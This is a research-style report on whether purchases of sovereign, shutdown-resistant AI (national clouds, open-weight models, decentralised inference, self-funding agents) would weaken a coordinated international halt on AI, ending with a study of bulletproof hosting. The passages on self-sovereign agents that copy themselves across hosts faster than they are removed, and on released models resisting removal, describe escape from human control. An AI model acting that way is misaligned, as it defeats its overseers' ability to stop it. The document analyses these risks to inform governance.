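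From level 2 upwards, an independent auditor must check the claims. A foreign-owned provider can still qualify for level 2 if it shows that no foreign country can disrupt its service and that its owner can't make it apply foreign sanctions. It must also block any remote feature in foreign software that could disrupt the system and have a plan for moving to other software if a foreign government imposes restrictions.

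Irion and Chavez disagree about what this means for American companies. Irion expects level 2 to leave room for their sovereign clouds, while Chavez writes that the Act threatens to shut them out of the middle levels. A strict reading favours Chavez, because an American-owned provider can't show that disruption is impossible if a sanctions order overrides every contract. The European Commission says that the special versions cloud companies have launched for Europe don't solve this problem. But auditors will decide how much prevention is enough, and each provider may choose any independent and competent auditor.

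Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control and requires staff to be EU citizens. The Commission could make an exception for providers from a country that had safeguards against unauthorised access and disruption.

Level 4 has no such exception, and it requires a higher grade of cybersecurity certificate. The biggest difference is in the software. A level 3 provider can use foreign software if it audits the security-relevant parts and has a plan for replacing it. A level 4 provider must show that no foreign country or company has effective control over how its software is designed, maintained and developed. Such control includes influence over which security flaws the developers fix and whether the software has a long-term future.

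Few services could meet this standard today. American firms dominate almost every major layer of software in Europe, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). It is also unclear how an auditor would treat a Chinese or American open-weight model. The provider could modify its own copy, but a foreign company would decide what went into the next version.

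The annex excludes hardware, so even a cloud with American-designed chips in every server could reach level 4, the top level. Irion wants the Act to cover critical hardware because dependence on software and dependence on hardware are closely connected. The exclusion is probably practical, since a rule against foreign AI chips would leave European clouds with very little to run AI on.

No level is meant to protect a service from European governments. Providers may still apply foreign sanctions that are legitimate under EU or national law, so if the EU joined an international halt and passed a law to carry it out, a level 4 cloud would have to stop like any other. The Act might make a halt easier for officials to carry out, because auditors could ask providers for the street address of every site they use, including backups, and the EU would keep a central register of approved services.

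The Act was still a proposal on November 18, 2026, and may change a good deal. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reported in late November that the advantage the draft gives European providers may disappear from the final text. The Commission expects most public services won't need the highest levels. For now, the top level mainly shows how much a government would have to demand to remove foreign control of a cloud's software. The chips would still come from abroad.

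### National data centres built on imported chips

A country can also buy its own machines. Nvidia sells governments and telecoms companies "AI factories", which combine chips, networking and software in one design. Some can be running within 90 days. Ooredoo, a Qatari telecoms company, is working with Nvidia on several in the Middle East, and Telconet has one in Ecuador for uses such as urban safety.

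If the US government turned against the owner of such a centre, the chips would go on working, but the owner would lose access to new chips, spare parts, technical support and probably software updates. Chavez notes that Washington can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". According to Meinhardt and colleagues, customers who switch from Nvidia to AMD or Intel have to rewrite much of their code, and both companies are also American.

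The centre would lose computing power slowly. If 5% of its chips failed each year and the owner could not replace any, it would still have about 77% after five years. It would fall behind centres with newer chips long before its machines wore out. This would matter most if the owner was training models, and much less if it was running a finished model to process insurance claims.

Washington has sometimes softened its own restrictions. It licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing telecoms networks running, and let American users of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, receive updates for a time after banning it. Chavez points out that officials did this at their discretion, without a clear rule, so a buyer can't count on the same treatment.

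A local data centre gives little protection if someone else owns the model it runs. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 initiatives under the OpenAI for Countries programme in June 2026. About half involve building data centres in the partner country that can run OpenAI's models. The partner can adapt a model to its language and public services but can't inspect or modify the underlying system, and OpenAI says it isn't trying to help countries own their models. If the US government ordered OpenAI to withdraw, the partner might be left with a working data centre but no right or ability to use the model. OpenAI can also withdraw without an order, as it did when it shelved its data centre project in Britain.

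A few companies are trying to replace the imported chips. SiPearl in France designs processors, Rapidus in Japan is building advanced chip manufacturing, and Mastiska in the United Arab Emirates wants to supply countries in the Global South. None of them is close to letting a large AI data centre run without American designs.

The owner's government can still close a national data centre in an afternoon, so a collective halt depends on whether that government joins. If it refused, the other states could stop supplying chips, but that might take years to work, which is too slow for a halt meant to deal with an urgent danger.

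### Open-weight models on the buyer's own machines

With an open-weight model, the buyer doesn't need the developer's continued cooperation. Nobody can recall published weights, so the health agency's copy will work as before even if the developer withdraws the licence or deletes the original file.

Open models are good enough for a lot of work. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February that the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models. If that is still true, an agency that downloads one of them in December 2026 gets a model at least as capable as the leading closed models were at the end of 2025.

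Small language models run on ordinary computers, while large ones need powerful servers, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and they should fit in the memory of the chips running the model if it is to answer quickly. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them holds about 1.1 terabytes. That leaves little space for the working data of each conversation, so a busy office would want a second server or a compressed version of the model. An eight-chip server probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a ministry or a bank can afford but most individuals can't.

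Many countries already depend on published weights. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies building models for local languages rely heavily on adapting American open-weight ones. This dependence is milder than depending on a subscription, because if the American developers stopped publishing, these companies would keep the models they had and miss only later versions. The loss would grow as the old models fell further behind, as it does for a data centre that can't buy new chips.

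Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open models to reduce dependence, but warn that running them at scale usually still requires proprietary hardware and cloud services. A firm that runs an open-weight model on rented American servers no longer depends on the model's developer, but it still depends on the cloud company. The US government can cut off the firm's access to those servers, even though it can't recall the weights.

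A model on the buyer's own machines keeps running even if a foreign government orders it to stop. The buyer's own government can forbid its use, and hospitals, banks and ministries would almost certainly obey, because they have inspectors and auditors and a lot to lose. A small company with one server, or a person using a smaller model at home, could ignore the ban with a fair chance of going unnoticed.

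A collective halt faces the same difficulty in every country at once. It could still work despite many hidden copies if the danger comes from systems that need thousands of chips, but it would fail if a single copy were dangerous enough.

### Computing time from strangers

In a decentralised inference service, independent owners of computers run AI models for customers, who usually pay in cryptocurrency. "Inference" means using a trained model to produce answers. The customer and the computer's owner needn't know each other's identity.

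*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) names two existing services of roughly this kind. Venice.ai sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account. Phala rents out computing in protected areas of a chip, where even the machine's owner can't read or alter what is running. Hu and Long conclude that buying computing power this way requires nobody's permission.

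That is true for the buyer, but it doesn't make the service hard to stop. A company that runs a website selling answers to anonymous customers is not itself hidden from the police, and a court can order it to close the site. The protected area of a chip stops the machine's owner from tampering with a program, but the owner can still unplug the machine.

These services also remain marginal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of the field, found that mainstream AI has yet to see real adoption of decentralised infrastructure management. Developers have mostly shown that decentralised AI is possible, and have done much less to compare its cost with that of ordinary providers. The survey also describes many cryptocurrency projects as decentralised "in name only". A government would still have an ordinary company or small group to pursue in those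 cases.

Supporters often point to the reliability of blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together. Bitcoin's has had no major outage for well over a decade, though others have failed repeatedly. But keeping a record of payments takes far less computing than running a large AI model, and thousands of modest machines can each keep a full copy of the record. Far fewer people own a server that can hold a terabyte of weights, and these servers are expensive, hot and fairly easy to notice.

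An order from the US government would remove only the American machines and companies from such a network, and an order from the health agency's own government would remove only the local ones. Many states acting together could also close the websites and put pressure on cryptocurrency exchanges. A few scattered machines might keep running, but the service would probably be slower and worse.

### Agents that pay their own bills

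Some researchers expect AI agents that own money and pay for the computers they run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can get and spend the resources it needs, and act online, without ongoing human involvement. In its full form, the agent would also adapt its methods as conditions changed, and move or copy itself between computers so that no single party could easily shut it down.

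A crypto wallet gives the agent only part of this independence. The wallet is in effect a secret key that authorises payments on a blockchain, so no bank can close the account. But the agent is a program that has to run on somebody's computer, and unless that computer is powerful enough to run a large model, the agent also has to buy answers from a model running elsewhere. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that pays its own costs but runs on one host stops when the host stops it, however much money it has. The money stays on the blockchain, but nothing is running that can spend it.

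Copies on several hosts would make the agent harder to stop. Each host can switch off its own copy, but someone has to contact all of them. According to Qu and colleagues, the agent survives only if new copies start faster than people remove the old ones. Authorities can therefore stop it by finding copies more quickly, or by making it harder to rent computers without identification.

The agent would also have to earn more than it spent on models, servers, tools, fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. At that rate, the blogging agent would have made a profit of about $30. In one 2025 test, leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the freelance projects they were given. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure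 is out of date, but there is still little evidence that any agent can support itself for long.

The best-known experiment is Spore.fun, which began in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that Spore.fun's agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. Some lines of agents survived in the market and others died out. The experiment shows that people have built agents with several of these features, and that those agents can run out of money.

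Hu and Fangting describe the infrastructure that such agents run on as designed so that nobody can shut it down. Their paper is speculative design, which uses an imagined future to raise questions, and much of it concerns a fictional technical standard from 2035. It also identifies ways to restrict an agent that nobody controls. Websites can stop listing it, companies that issue digital currencies can freeze its funds, and services that supply outside data can refuse to serve it. An agent that can't pay stops working, though anyone who sends it money may be able to revive it.

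For now, a self-sovereign agent is about as hard to stop as the hosts and models it uses. An agent running on one American server is easier to stop than a ministry's open-weight model. An agent with its own model and copies in many countries would be much harder to stop, and would be the only product here whose buyer might also lose the ability to stop it.

### How each product would fare

| Product | Order from Washington | Order from the buyer's own government | Halt by many states together |
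|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud run by an American company | Stops, perhaps after a court fight | Stops | Stops quickly, through a few companies |
| Cloud run by a local company on American software | Runs at first, but loses updates and support | Stops | Stops if the buyer's government joins; otherwise declines without updates |
| Disconnected cloud | Runs, with ageing software and models | Stops | Stops if the buyer's government joins, but outsiders may be unable to check |
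| National data centre running a foreign company's closed model | Chips work, but the buyer may lose the model | Stops | Developer can be ordered to withdraw the model |
| National data centre running a model it holds | Runs for years, but can't easily expand or replace chips | Stops | Stops if the buyer's government joins; otherwise declines slowly |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Runs | Large organisations stop; small hidden users may not | Most use stops, but nobody can recall the copies |
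| Decentralised inference service | Loses American machines and companies | Loses local machines and law-abiding users | Shrinks severely; some machines may survive |
| Self-sovereign agent on one host | Stops if the host or its model supplier is American | Stops if the host is in the country | Stops if the host's government joins |
| Self-sovereign agent with copies on many hosts (not yet shown to last) | Loses its American copies | Loses its local copies | Survives only if it copies itself faster than hosts remove it |

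## How could separate purchases weaken everyone's ability to halt?

Most buyers choose protection against a cutoff without thinking about a worldwide halt, and for their own purposes they don't need to. Suppose a German insurer sees a 5% chance each year that the US government will cut off its AI service, and expects a cutoff to cost $20 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. If a system that the US government can't switch off costs $600,000 a year more than the ordinary service, the insurer gains $400,000 a year on average by buying it.

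The case for buying the protection depends on the 5% figure, which is a guess. At these prices the insurer breaks even at a 3% chance of a cutoff, so an insurer who agrees with Reiners that Europe's fears of a cutoff are overblown might keep the ordinary service. The case also depends on how well the protection works, since a system that withstood only half of all cutoffs would save $0.5 million a year, which is less than it costs.

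The insurer's calculation leaves out any effect on a future halt. Its new system might make a halt slightly harder, but nearly all of that harm would fall on other people, which economists call an external cost. Even a tiny effect could matter. If a reliable way to halt AI were worth $100 billion a year to the world (another invented figure), a purchase that cut the chance of success by four in a million would do $0.4 million of harm, as much as the insurer gains. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and the insurer has no reason to try.

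*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a similar problem among governments. One dominant country supplies a service, such as international payments, that works better the more people use it. The country can threaten to withdraw the service to win money or political concessions. Other governments anticipate this, so they subsidise a domestic alternative and restrict the foreign service. In the simplest version of the model, each government does best by cutting its country off completely, and every country ends up worse off than if there had been no threats and no defences. Each government protects itself too much because it ignores the effect on the others. The harm in this model comes from losing the benefits of a shared system, and a weaker ability to halt AI would be an additional harm.

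So far, governments have mostly worried about things other than catastrophe, though one might expect them to do better than the insurer because their own citizens would suffer. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the June 2026 cutoff, reports that debates about sovereign AI rarely focus on shared dangers such as biological attacks or rogue AI agents, which many governments see as remote. Even the Fable order, which officials justified by a possible danger, was discussed abroad mainly as an example of American power.

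### More authorities, more chances of a refusal

When a buyer moves the switch to its own government, a worldwide halt needs one more government's agreement. Suppose a halt works only if every government with a switch complies, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying. With k governments, the chance that all comply is 0.9^k, which is 59% for five and 35% for ten. For a halt involving ten governments to have a 90% chance of working, each would have to be about 99% likely to comply.

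*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that governments in 67 countries were backing sovereign AI projects by mid-2026. If all 67 had to comply, the formula would give less than one chance in a thousand that they all would. This shows how quickly the problem grows if the assumptions hold, though it can't be a realistic forecast.

A government could refuse without being selfish or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) studies groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge it imperfectly. If any one member can take a harmful action, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, while an action that needs everyone can be blocked by the most pessimistic member. The paper gives the example of a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr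 if everything in the world weeps for him, but he stays dead because one giantess does not weep.

In one of their examples, each member's estimate of an action's value has a typical error as large as the value. Each member then misjudges whether the action is good or harmful about 16% of the time. If a worthwhile halt needs four governments to agree, that error rate gives a roughly even chance that at least one will refuse by mistake.

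### Where the multiplication misleads

Governments watch one another, sign treaties and react to the same events, so their decisions aren't independent. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, and a crisis would push many governments the same way at once. If ten governments always made the same choice, the chance that all comply would be 0.9, the same as for one. As long as one government's compliance never makes another's less likely, the chance that all ten comply is between 0.35, the figure for independent decisions, and 0.9.

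But one government's decision to join can make another less likely to join, and research on other global problems helps explain when this happens. According to *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but they can coordinate relatively easily, because then each state wants to act as the others do. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes both situations. Sometimes each country will eliminate a disease if it is sure that the others will too. In other cases, the last country doesn't gain enough from eliminating it, even though the world would, so the others have to pay or pressure it.

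A government that expects advanced AI to kill everyone will gladly halt AI development if its rivals do. But one that considers this far-fetched might prefer to let its rivals stop and then overtake them, which is a bigger temptation than anything a country gains by keeping a disease. Getting that government to join a treaty would take persuasion or pressure, and both would be harder if it had a large AI industry of its own.

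*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must cover every country, but that the US and China together could bring other developers in or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. On that view, the number of off switches matters less than whether the two governments agree. But the plan depends on other countries needing American or Chinese technology, and buyers of sovereign AI are trying to reduce that need.

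A halt may also succeed without everyone's compliance. If any eight of ten authorities are enough, the chance of success rises from 35% to 93%. What the holdouts could do by themselves therefore matters a great deal. At present, few could do much at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* contrasts scattered national projects, costing a few billion dollars each, with the more than $700 billion in capital spending expected from just five American companies in 2026. CNAS finds that about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion. A country that refused to pause work on one of these small models would not endanger anyone.

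Finally, having just one switch doesn't help if its holder won't use it. A halt is less likely if it depends on one government with a 30% chance of agreeing than if it needs all of ten governments that each independently have a 90% chance, which gives about 35% overall.

### Changes that are hard to undo

Barnett asks more broadly what could make governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. The paper identifies 15 pathways and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them. It doesn't specifically analyse purchases of shutdown-proof AI, so the middle column below is an inference from the products on sale.

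| Pathway | How purchases might contribute | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI chips become too hard to track | Many buyers install or stockpile their own | Difficult to reverse |
| Developers can train dangerous models across small sites | Decentralised networks pay for better methods | Difficult to reverse |
| Someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Demand for downloadable models encourages publication | Almost impossible to reverse |
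| Someone releases a model that can survive without human help | Self-funding agents give developers practice | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Public services build their work around it | Difficult to reverse |
| AI development spreads to more countries | National programmes become more capable | Difficult to reverse |
| States refuse international inspection | More AI sits in military or secret sites | Reversible |

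Barnett also considers continued progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient technique. Purchases of protected AI probably have little to do with that progress or with lobbying by AI companies, which Barnett rates as reversible.

The spread of hardware is the pathway most clearly linked to sales. Large data centres still hold most AI computing power, but the absolute number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Even if inspectors knew where 95% of the world's chips were, a restraint regime could fail if the other 5% were enough for a large training run. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips. Barnett recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely, which would make a halt easier to enforce but is the arrangement many buyers of sovereign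 AI want to escape.

The release of a dangerous model is worse, because a halt would then have to cover every machine that could run it. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor, so the first harmful release might look like a useful research tool. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist removal, governments might have only desperate measures left. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers setting off electromagnetic pulses high above the ground to disable electronics, and doubts that even this would be enough, because some data centres have shielding.

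Organizations can depend on AI without buying a shutdown-proof product. A hospital that uses AI to read scans will object to losing it no matter who owns the servers. Barnett's regime would spare existing models, so a hospital with its own copy could support a pause without giving anything up. But it would probably fight hard against a recall of that model, because it would have paid for machines and staff to make sure it never lost the service.

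Barnett finds no clear point of no return on any of these pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained whether it will be dangerous. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as keeping records of chip sales. It is a weaker argument for denying a country its own data centre, because the country would suffer a definite loss now to avoid a harm that nobody can estimate.

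### The case for spreading control

Many people would see more off switches as an improvement. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign AI as a way for countries to influence, develop and use the technology in line with their own interests. Those interests can include safety. A country that relies on one foreign service can ban it at home only by giving up everything built on it. If the country also runs its own model, it can ban a foreign model it considers dangerous and keep its tax office and hospitals working. It will also have officials and engineers who know where the machines are and how to turn them off. The country still couldn't stop a dangerous model running in California, but it couldn't do that if it relied on imported AI either.

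If only one party held the switch, it could also abuse that power. Barnett and Scher, who want the world to be able to halt AI for decades, consider a scenario in which the US government races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere. They rate the risks of permanent bad government, war and losing control of AI as high in that scenario. Even under their own plan, in which many countries would hold the switch, they rate the risk of permanent bad government as medium.

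Spreading control also protects against mistaken halts. Suppose again that each authority misjudges a proposed halt 16% of the time. If the halt would do more harm than good, one authority acting alone will wrongly order it 16% of the time, but five that must all agree will do so only about once in 10,000 times. However, requiring all five to agree also means that a worthwhile halt will fail 58% of the time, compared with 16% under one authority.

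Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Fable's 19 days offline did its users fairly little harm. A 30-year moratorium on a technology that would have cured diseases could lead to millions of deaths. But if the danger is human extinction, a failed halt can't be put right later, and a 58% failure rate is terrible. People who think extinction is a serious possibility will tend to want few switches, while people who worry more about governments will want many.

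*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede the historical record doesn't support their advice to go along with the group. People who acted without permission have often done a lot of good. But nobody would have survived to record an act that killed everyone, so the record is poor evidence about risks of that kind.

### How cutoffs create demand for protection

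A cutoff by one government can make later halts harder. Suppose the insurer put the yearly chance of a cutoff at 2% before June 2026. Its expected loss was then $0.4 million, less than the $0.6 million cost of protection, so it bought nothing. After reading about Fable, it raises its estimate to 5% and buys. Even if it later returns to its 2% estimate, it will probably keep the system, possibly for years, because it has already paid for the machines.

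Chavez warns Washington that if it uses its power to cut customers off too often, they will leave and the power will lose its value. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, the dominant country similarly gains by limiting its threats, because other countries then stay in its network. They also find that power rises steeply as a country approaches complete control of a product. A country that controls 95% of the supply has far more power than one that controls 85%, since the extra 10% available elsewhere may be enough to meet a medium-sized customer's needs. Losing a few customers to a viable rival could thus reduce Washington's influence by more than the lost sales suggest. It could weaken a future halt just as much, but only if the rival supplier refused to take part.

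Satellite navigation is a real example. In the 1990s, Europeans relied on GPS, which the US military runs, and the US deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments decided to build their own system, Galileo, and its supporters said the main reason was that the US could shut off GPS at will. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, put the likelihood of that happening to Europe at nil. In 2000 the White House stopped degrading the signal, years ahead of schedule, partly because it feared the practice was encouraging other countries to build rivals, but Europe went ahead with Galileo. In 2007 the US promised to build future satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, and Chavez notes that this didn't persuade Europe to go back to relying on GPS either.

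Lewis also thinks that national pride and commercial hopes drove Galileo, so better American behaviour might not have prevented it. The same is true of sovereign AI. CNAS reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear a cutoff, but the number of these models was already roughly doubling every year before anyone lost access to Fable. The June order probably added to this trend, but it is too early to say how much.

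Galileo's later history is more encouraging. The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam civilian navigation signals in a war zone so that an enemy couldn't use them. Galileo's planned frequencies overlapped with the American military signal, so jamming one would have jammed both. The US first pressed European defence ministries to keep Galileo off those frequencies, then accepted in 2003 that it couldn't stop the project and negotiated. According to AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007), the Europeans moved their signals so that the US could jam Galileo, under agreed procedures, without jamming its own military signal. The allies could therefore still deny Galileo to an enemy, even though Europe had a system that Washington couldn't simply switch off.

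That deal was between two friendly parties and covered satellites that were mostly still on the ground. A similar deal for AI might need dozens of governments, some of them hostile to one another, and would have to cover machines already running. It would be easier to negotiate before the largest national data centres open.

### Which purchases damage a halt

Sovereign clouds run by American companies don't make a pause or a recall harder, and neither do accounts with two hosted services. A cloud that a local company runs on American software makes both a little harder because another government has to agree, but officials know where the cloud is and whom to call.

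Products that keep a finished model running out of others' reach make a recall harder. These include disconnected clouds, open-weight models on the buyer's own machines, decentralised services and, if anyone gets them to last, agents with copies on many hosts. For open-weight models, most of the difficulty arises when the developer publishes the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, a ministry that installs another copy barely makes a recall harder, and the ministry's copy is among the easiest to find. The ministry's purchase matters more if it encourages developers to publish the next model, which might be dangerous. None of these products does much to prevent a pause in training new models, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

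The main risk to a pause comes from large stocks of chips in countries that might refuse to join, or in places that inspectors can't enter. An "AI factory" bought to answer citizens' questions can also train models. Infrastructure such as data centres made up 80% of the new sovereign projects that CNAS counted in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. Most are far too small to train a leading model today, but better training methods could reduce the number of chips needed. On the estimates Barnett collects, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate of improvement in the range, or about 1,700 after one year at the fastest. A national data centre that is harmless to a pause in 2026 could become a serious obstacle by 2030 even if it adds no chips.

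## How did bulletproof hosting sell resistance to takedown, and what disrupted it?

Criminals have been buying protection against shutdown for about twenty years. They need servers to run fake bank websites, store stolen data and control the computers they have infected, but ordinary hosting companies usually close their accounts once victims or police complain. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and promise to ignore or evade such complaints. Much like a ministry that fears a cutoff, their customers want a service that keeps running when an outsider demands that it stop. Researchers have studied the trade's prices and finances and many of its takedowns (forced removals or disconnections), so there is good evidence of how well the hosts keep their promise.

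### What customers paid for

The Russian Business Network, a hosting company in St Petersburg, was one of the first big sellers of bulletproof hosting. The security group iDefense estimated that it charged about $600 a month for a server and protection from takedowns, according to the blog Threat Level. The company denied serving criminals and compared the accusations to American exaggerations about Iraq's weapons. It found customers through referrals, chat rooms and a network of scouts, according to ASIS International's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008).

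Prices depended on how much trouble a customer was likely to cause. Goncharov's *Criminal Hideouts for Lease*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, found hosts charging as little as $2 a month for low-risk content. A physical server for riskier material cost around $70, and one for the most dangerous projects cost $300 or more. Criminals can't sue a host if their server disappears, so buyers relied on forum reviews and on how long a host had kept the same name. New hosts sometimes offered a guarantee of at least $1,000.

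Many hosts ignored complaints, and some advertised it. In 2025, a host called Virtualine boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). ("Abuse" is the industry's word for misuse of a server.) But ignoring complaints keeps a site online only if nobody else can turn off its servers.

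### Hosts that owned their networks

The early hosts ran their own networks, so no hosting company could remove them, but they still relied on larger carriers, known as upstream providers, to reach the rest of the internet. In October 2007, *Shadowy Russian Firm Seen as Conduit for Cybercrime* (Krebs, 2007) reported security experts' complaints that Russian authorities had done little to help close the Russian Business Network. Less than a month later, several of the network's main upstream providers dropped it and it gave up most of its internet addresses, according to The Washington Post (2007). Within days, Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) reported that it had apparently moved its services to other countries.

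McColo was also cut off a year later, and several organisations measured the effect. The people controlling it were in Moscow, but its servers were in California. These included the control servers for six major botnets, which are networks of infected computers that send spam on command. On November 11, 2008, McColo's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, writes that both companies made the decision themselves, after complaints to McColo had achieved nothing.

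Spam fell as soon as McColo was disconnected. *Another one bytes the dust*, by the spam-tracking organisation Spamhaus, reported about 60% fewer delivery attempts, and Google (2009) reported a 70% drop in spam. Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia. The infected computers sent spam again until Telia cancelled the connection within hours. This is strong evidence that the first disconnection caused the fall.

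Spam stayed below its old level for about four months. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that it began to rise after two weeks. By January it had grown 156% from its low point, to about three-quarters of its old level on Google's figures. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported a full recovery by the second half of March. Spamhaus had expected the recovery to take some time, because the infected computers were still trying to contact McColo and the gangs would have to infect new ones.

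Later disconnections reduced spam for even less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN was closed, and in two days after Real Host was. These hosts may have mattered less to spammers than McColo did, but Google had also seen signs after McColo's closure that the gangs were building botnets to survive a similar loss. Spam volume in early 2010 was 6% higher than a year before, although it had still been recovering for much of that earlier period.

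### Renting from legitimate companies

A host with its own network was easy to identify because researchers could look for networks with an unusual concentration of crime. Other companies could then block all traffic from those networks. Newer hosts avoided this by renting servers from many legitimate companies and reselling them. Their customers' traffic then mixed with that of ordinary businesses, so blocking it all would also have blocked many innocent websites.

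*The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) reports that most of the hosts Spamhaus now tracks split their business among several companies. The owner of the data centre refers a complaint to the firm that keeps machines there, and that firm refers it to the owner of the servers. The servers' owner may know the offender only by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. Some of these companies secretly belong to the same people. Spamhaus knows of cases in which one of the companies received a police request and told the host's operators about it.

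Owning a data centre has become a disadvantage for hosts in Western countries, because they can't easily move it when police take an interest. After a raid in 2020, a Dutch host that owned its building and network removed most of its phishing sites, malware and botnet controllers. Arnold thinks the host has restricted its customers' abuse to pirated films and similar content ever since. The raid didn't close the company, but it seems to have reduced the harm for five years, much longer than disconnecting McColo did.

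### The accounts of MaxiDed

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a large reseller of bulletproof hosting, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed its records from January 2011 to May 2018, giving researchers their first detailed inside view of such a business.

MaxiDed was a company in Dominica with no network of its own. It ran an online shop where 14 outside merchants listed servers from a total of 394 legitimate hosting companies. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Customers did not know the merchants existed. MaxiDed handled customers and payments, while the merchants took the risk of dealing with the hosting companies.

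Each listing specified what kinds of abuse the merchant would allow. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if it allowed some abuse and $95 if it didn't. For virtual servers, which share a machine with others, the medians were $35 and $25. The premium was therefore 40% to 54%, much less than earlier accounts of the trade had suggested. It was higher for the riskiest uses:

| Riskiest use allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Rentals that ended early |
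|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| Pirated files, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Anonymous connections, file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Gambling, link spam, unlicensed pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Faking the source of traffic, usually for attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

The prices are for servers on offer, whether or not anyone rented them. They aren't adjusted for how powerful the machines were or where they were located, so part of the difference may reflect better hardware.

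Customers who paid this premium got little resistance to takedown. They paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut down the server. MaxiDed charged extra to move a customer to a new server, and its staff asked one customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on. Customers with the riskiest uses protected themselves by renting for short periods and keeping little they couldn't replace. A similar share of rentals ended early at every risk level, but the riskiest rentals were only a third as long. Hosting companies therefore shut down those servers roughly three to four times as often per day of use as servers that allowed no abuse.

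Customers paid the premium mainly for a seller that knowingly allowed their activity, wouldn't end the contract because of it, and would provide another server for a fee. Noroozian and colleagues think "agile abuse enabler" would be a more accurate name for such a business than "bulletproof host".

An AI seller could similarly promise to replace any machine that somebody shut down. This is easy for websites that run on a $35 server. It would be harder for a large open-weight model, which needs a far more expensive machine. Fewer companies rent out such machines, and they would probably look more closely at their customers.

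MaxiDed's hosting business made very little money. It had 308,396 registered accounts, but most seem to have been fake, and only 6,782 customers ever bought a server. About two-thirds of them bought at least one server that allowed abuse. Total revenue was $3.4 million, or about $500 per customer. After paying merchants and hosting companies, MaxiDed had $280,000 left from more than seven years of business, before staff and office costs. It lost money in 2017 and in the first months of 2018.

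The same people ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that became a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed, left about $400,000 of bills unpaid and made a profit of $4.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap, low-risk servers than as a business.

They also conclude that a shortage of customers, not of servers, limited MaxiDed's growth. The better evidence for this is its low revenue. MaxiDed took in less than half a million dollars a year on average, even though it was offering 2,921 packages that allowed abuse when it closed, while the largest of five rivals in the study had 55. Only about a fifth of MaxiDed's packages that allowed abuse ever sold, but that is weak evidence because merchants could easily copy listings from hosting companies' websites, so an unsold listing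 didn't mean an idle server.

### Where MaxiDed was vulnerable

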